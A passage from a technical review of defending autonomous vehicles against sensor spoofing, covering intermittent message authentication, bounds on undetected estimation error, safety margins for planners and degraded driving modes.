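Varying the tests makes attacks harder to hide. In Bonczek and colleagues' robot simulations, a second attack pattern got past the test for one-sided errors but raised the alarm rate of the test for random order. Using a longer record revealed more hidden patterns but delayed the alarms.

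### Occasional readings that the attacker cannot change

False readings that agree with one another can mislead a monitor indefinitely, but a single true reading can expose them. *Relaxing Integrity Requirements for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jovanov and Pajic, 2017) studies how often a car would need a true reading.

They consider an attacker inside the car's network who can alter the messages from every sensor. A message authentication code like Galileo's would expose any alteration. But the basic version of the CAN bus, the network found in most cars, carries only 64 bits of data per message. Adding a code to every message could overload the network, so the car adds one only at certain times. The attacker knows those times but not the key used to generate the codes.

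To stay undetected, the attacker has to leave the authenticated readings unaltered. If the estimate is far from the truth when one of these readings arrives, the reading produces a large residual and raises an alarm, so the attacker also has to keep the error small enough beforehand. Jovanov and Pajic prove that the error then stays within a limit, even if the attacker can alter every sensor's messages at all other times. The proof assumes linear motion, normally distributed noise, a Kalman filter and a residual test.

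In tests on simulated vehicles, one vehicle measured its position and speed 100 times a second. Without authentication, an undetected attacker could push the error past the permitted limit after four readings, or 0.04 seconds. Authenticating every 30th reading kept the error within the limit, but authenticating every 35th did not.

The other example was cruise control that had to estimate the acceleration of the car ahead from its distance and speed. Acceleration only shows up as a change in speed, so the system needed two authenticated readings in a row. Authenticating about 10% of the messages kept the error within the limit.

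To set that limit, the researchers chose maximum errors of 0.5 m in distance, 3.3 m/s in speed and 0.3 m/s² in acceleration, and combined them into a single number, 3.351, so the guarantee covers only the combined error. If the other errors were small, the guarantee alone would allow a distance error of over 3 m, which could be too much for a car following closely.

Related work supports the general result. In *Integrating Security in Resource-Constrained Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018), the possible error in an adaptive cruise control system could grow without limit when no measurements were authenticated. Authenticating every fourth measurement greatly reduced the possible error but did not remove it. *Attack-Resilient State Estimation with Intermittent Data Authentication* (2020) covers systems whose sensors authenticate at different times. It also shows that always authenticating a few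 sensors can protect a system, provided their readings are enough to work out its full state.

As with signed messages between vehicles, authentication does not help if the data are already false when the sensor signs them. Against an attacker outside the car, the equivalent of an authenticated reading is an occasional measurement from a source the attacker cannot reach, such as a known landmark. If another check limits how fast a false position can drift, then roughly

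largest undetected error = margin of the check + drift rate × time between trusted measurements

With a margin of 0.3 m, a drift of 0.1 m/s and a trusted measurement every two seconds, the error stays below about 0.5 m. Existing proofs do not cover this case, because a landmark is not always visible and the attacker may be able to time the attack.

### Planning for errors that the monitor misses

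Buerkle and colleagues suggest that a planner should assume the worst case for any value the monitor has flagged, though they did not test this. The same idea works for errors too small to flag if engineers know the largest error that can pass the monitor, because the planner can then leave room for it.

Suppose a car is following another at 20 m/s, can react in 0.5 seconds, and both cars can brake at 6 m/s². The gap it needs is

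own speed × reaction time + (own speed² − other car's speed²) / (2 × braking rate)

If both cars are doing 20 m/s, the gap is 10 m. The table shows how undetected errors increase it, if the other car is really closer and slower than reported:

| Largest undetected error | Reported gap needed |
|---|---|
| None | 10 m |
| 0.5 m and 1.4 m/s | 15 m |
| 1 m and 3 m/s | About 20 m |

A stricter monitor lets the car follow more closely but raises more false alarms. Developers can therefore choose the monitor's threshold and the planner's margin together, instead of setting the threshold first and assuming that undetected errors are harmless.

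A planner can treat an uncertain class the same way. If the detector reports a pedestrian but the track looks like a car's, the planner can allow for an object as wide as a car that may change direction as suddenly as a person, without deciding which label is right.

Margins around reported objects do not help with unreported ones. To guard against those, the car has to treat unconfirmed road as unknown, as it should when an attacker blinds its LiDAR, and drive slowly enough to stop before reaching it. Applying this rule to every hidden corner would make driving very slow, so engineers still have to decide which hidden objects are likely enough to plan for.

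### Degraded modes

When a car stops relying on a sensor, it may switch to a simpler driving mode that does not need it. This degraded mode is safer only if the attacker cannot also control the data it uses.

The cruise control example of Jovanov and Pajic involves a car in a degraded mode. In normal operation, the car receives the acceleration of the car ahead by radio, which lets it follow closely. If the radio link fails, the car has to estimate that acceleration from its own LiDAR. An attacker who can spoof the LiDAR might therefore jam the radio first, to remove a source that could expose the false distance. The car should increase the gap when it enters this mode, because it has less evidence and learns later that the car ahead is braking.

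Another option is to ignore the suspect sensors and calculate the vehicle's position from its own commands. Urbina and colleagues describe earlier work in which an industrial controller did this after detecting a sensor attack. For a car, this works only briefly, because the instability that helps an attacker also makes driving without feedback unsafe. At 25 m/s, a heading error of 0.01 radians moves the car 0.25 m sideways every second, so it would leave a normal lane in less than four seconds.

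The fallback needs at least one trustworthy measurement of whatever can go wrong fastest. For steering, that is the car's position in the lane, and for following another car, it is the distance to that car. If neither is available, the car should start slowing while its last reliable estimate is still accurate. The fallback also needs a strict condition for returning to normal driving, such as several seconds of agreement with an independent sensor. Otherwise an attacker could pause until the alarm clears and then resume.
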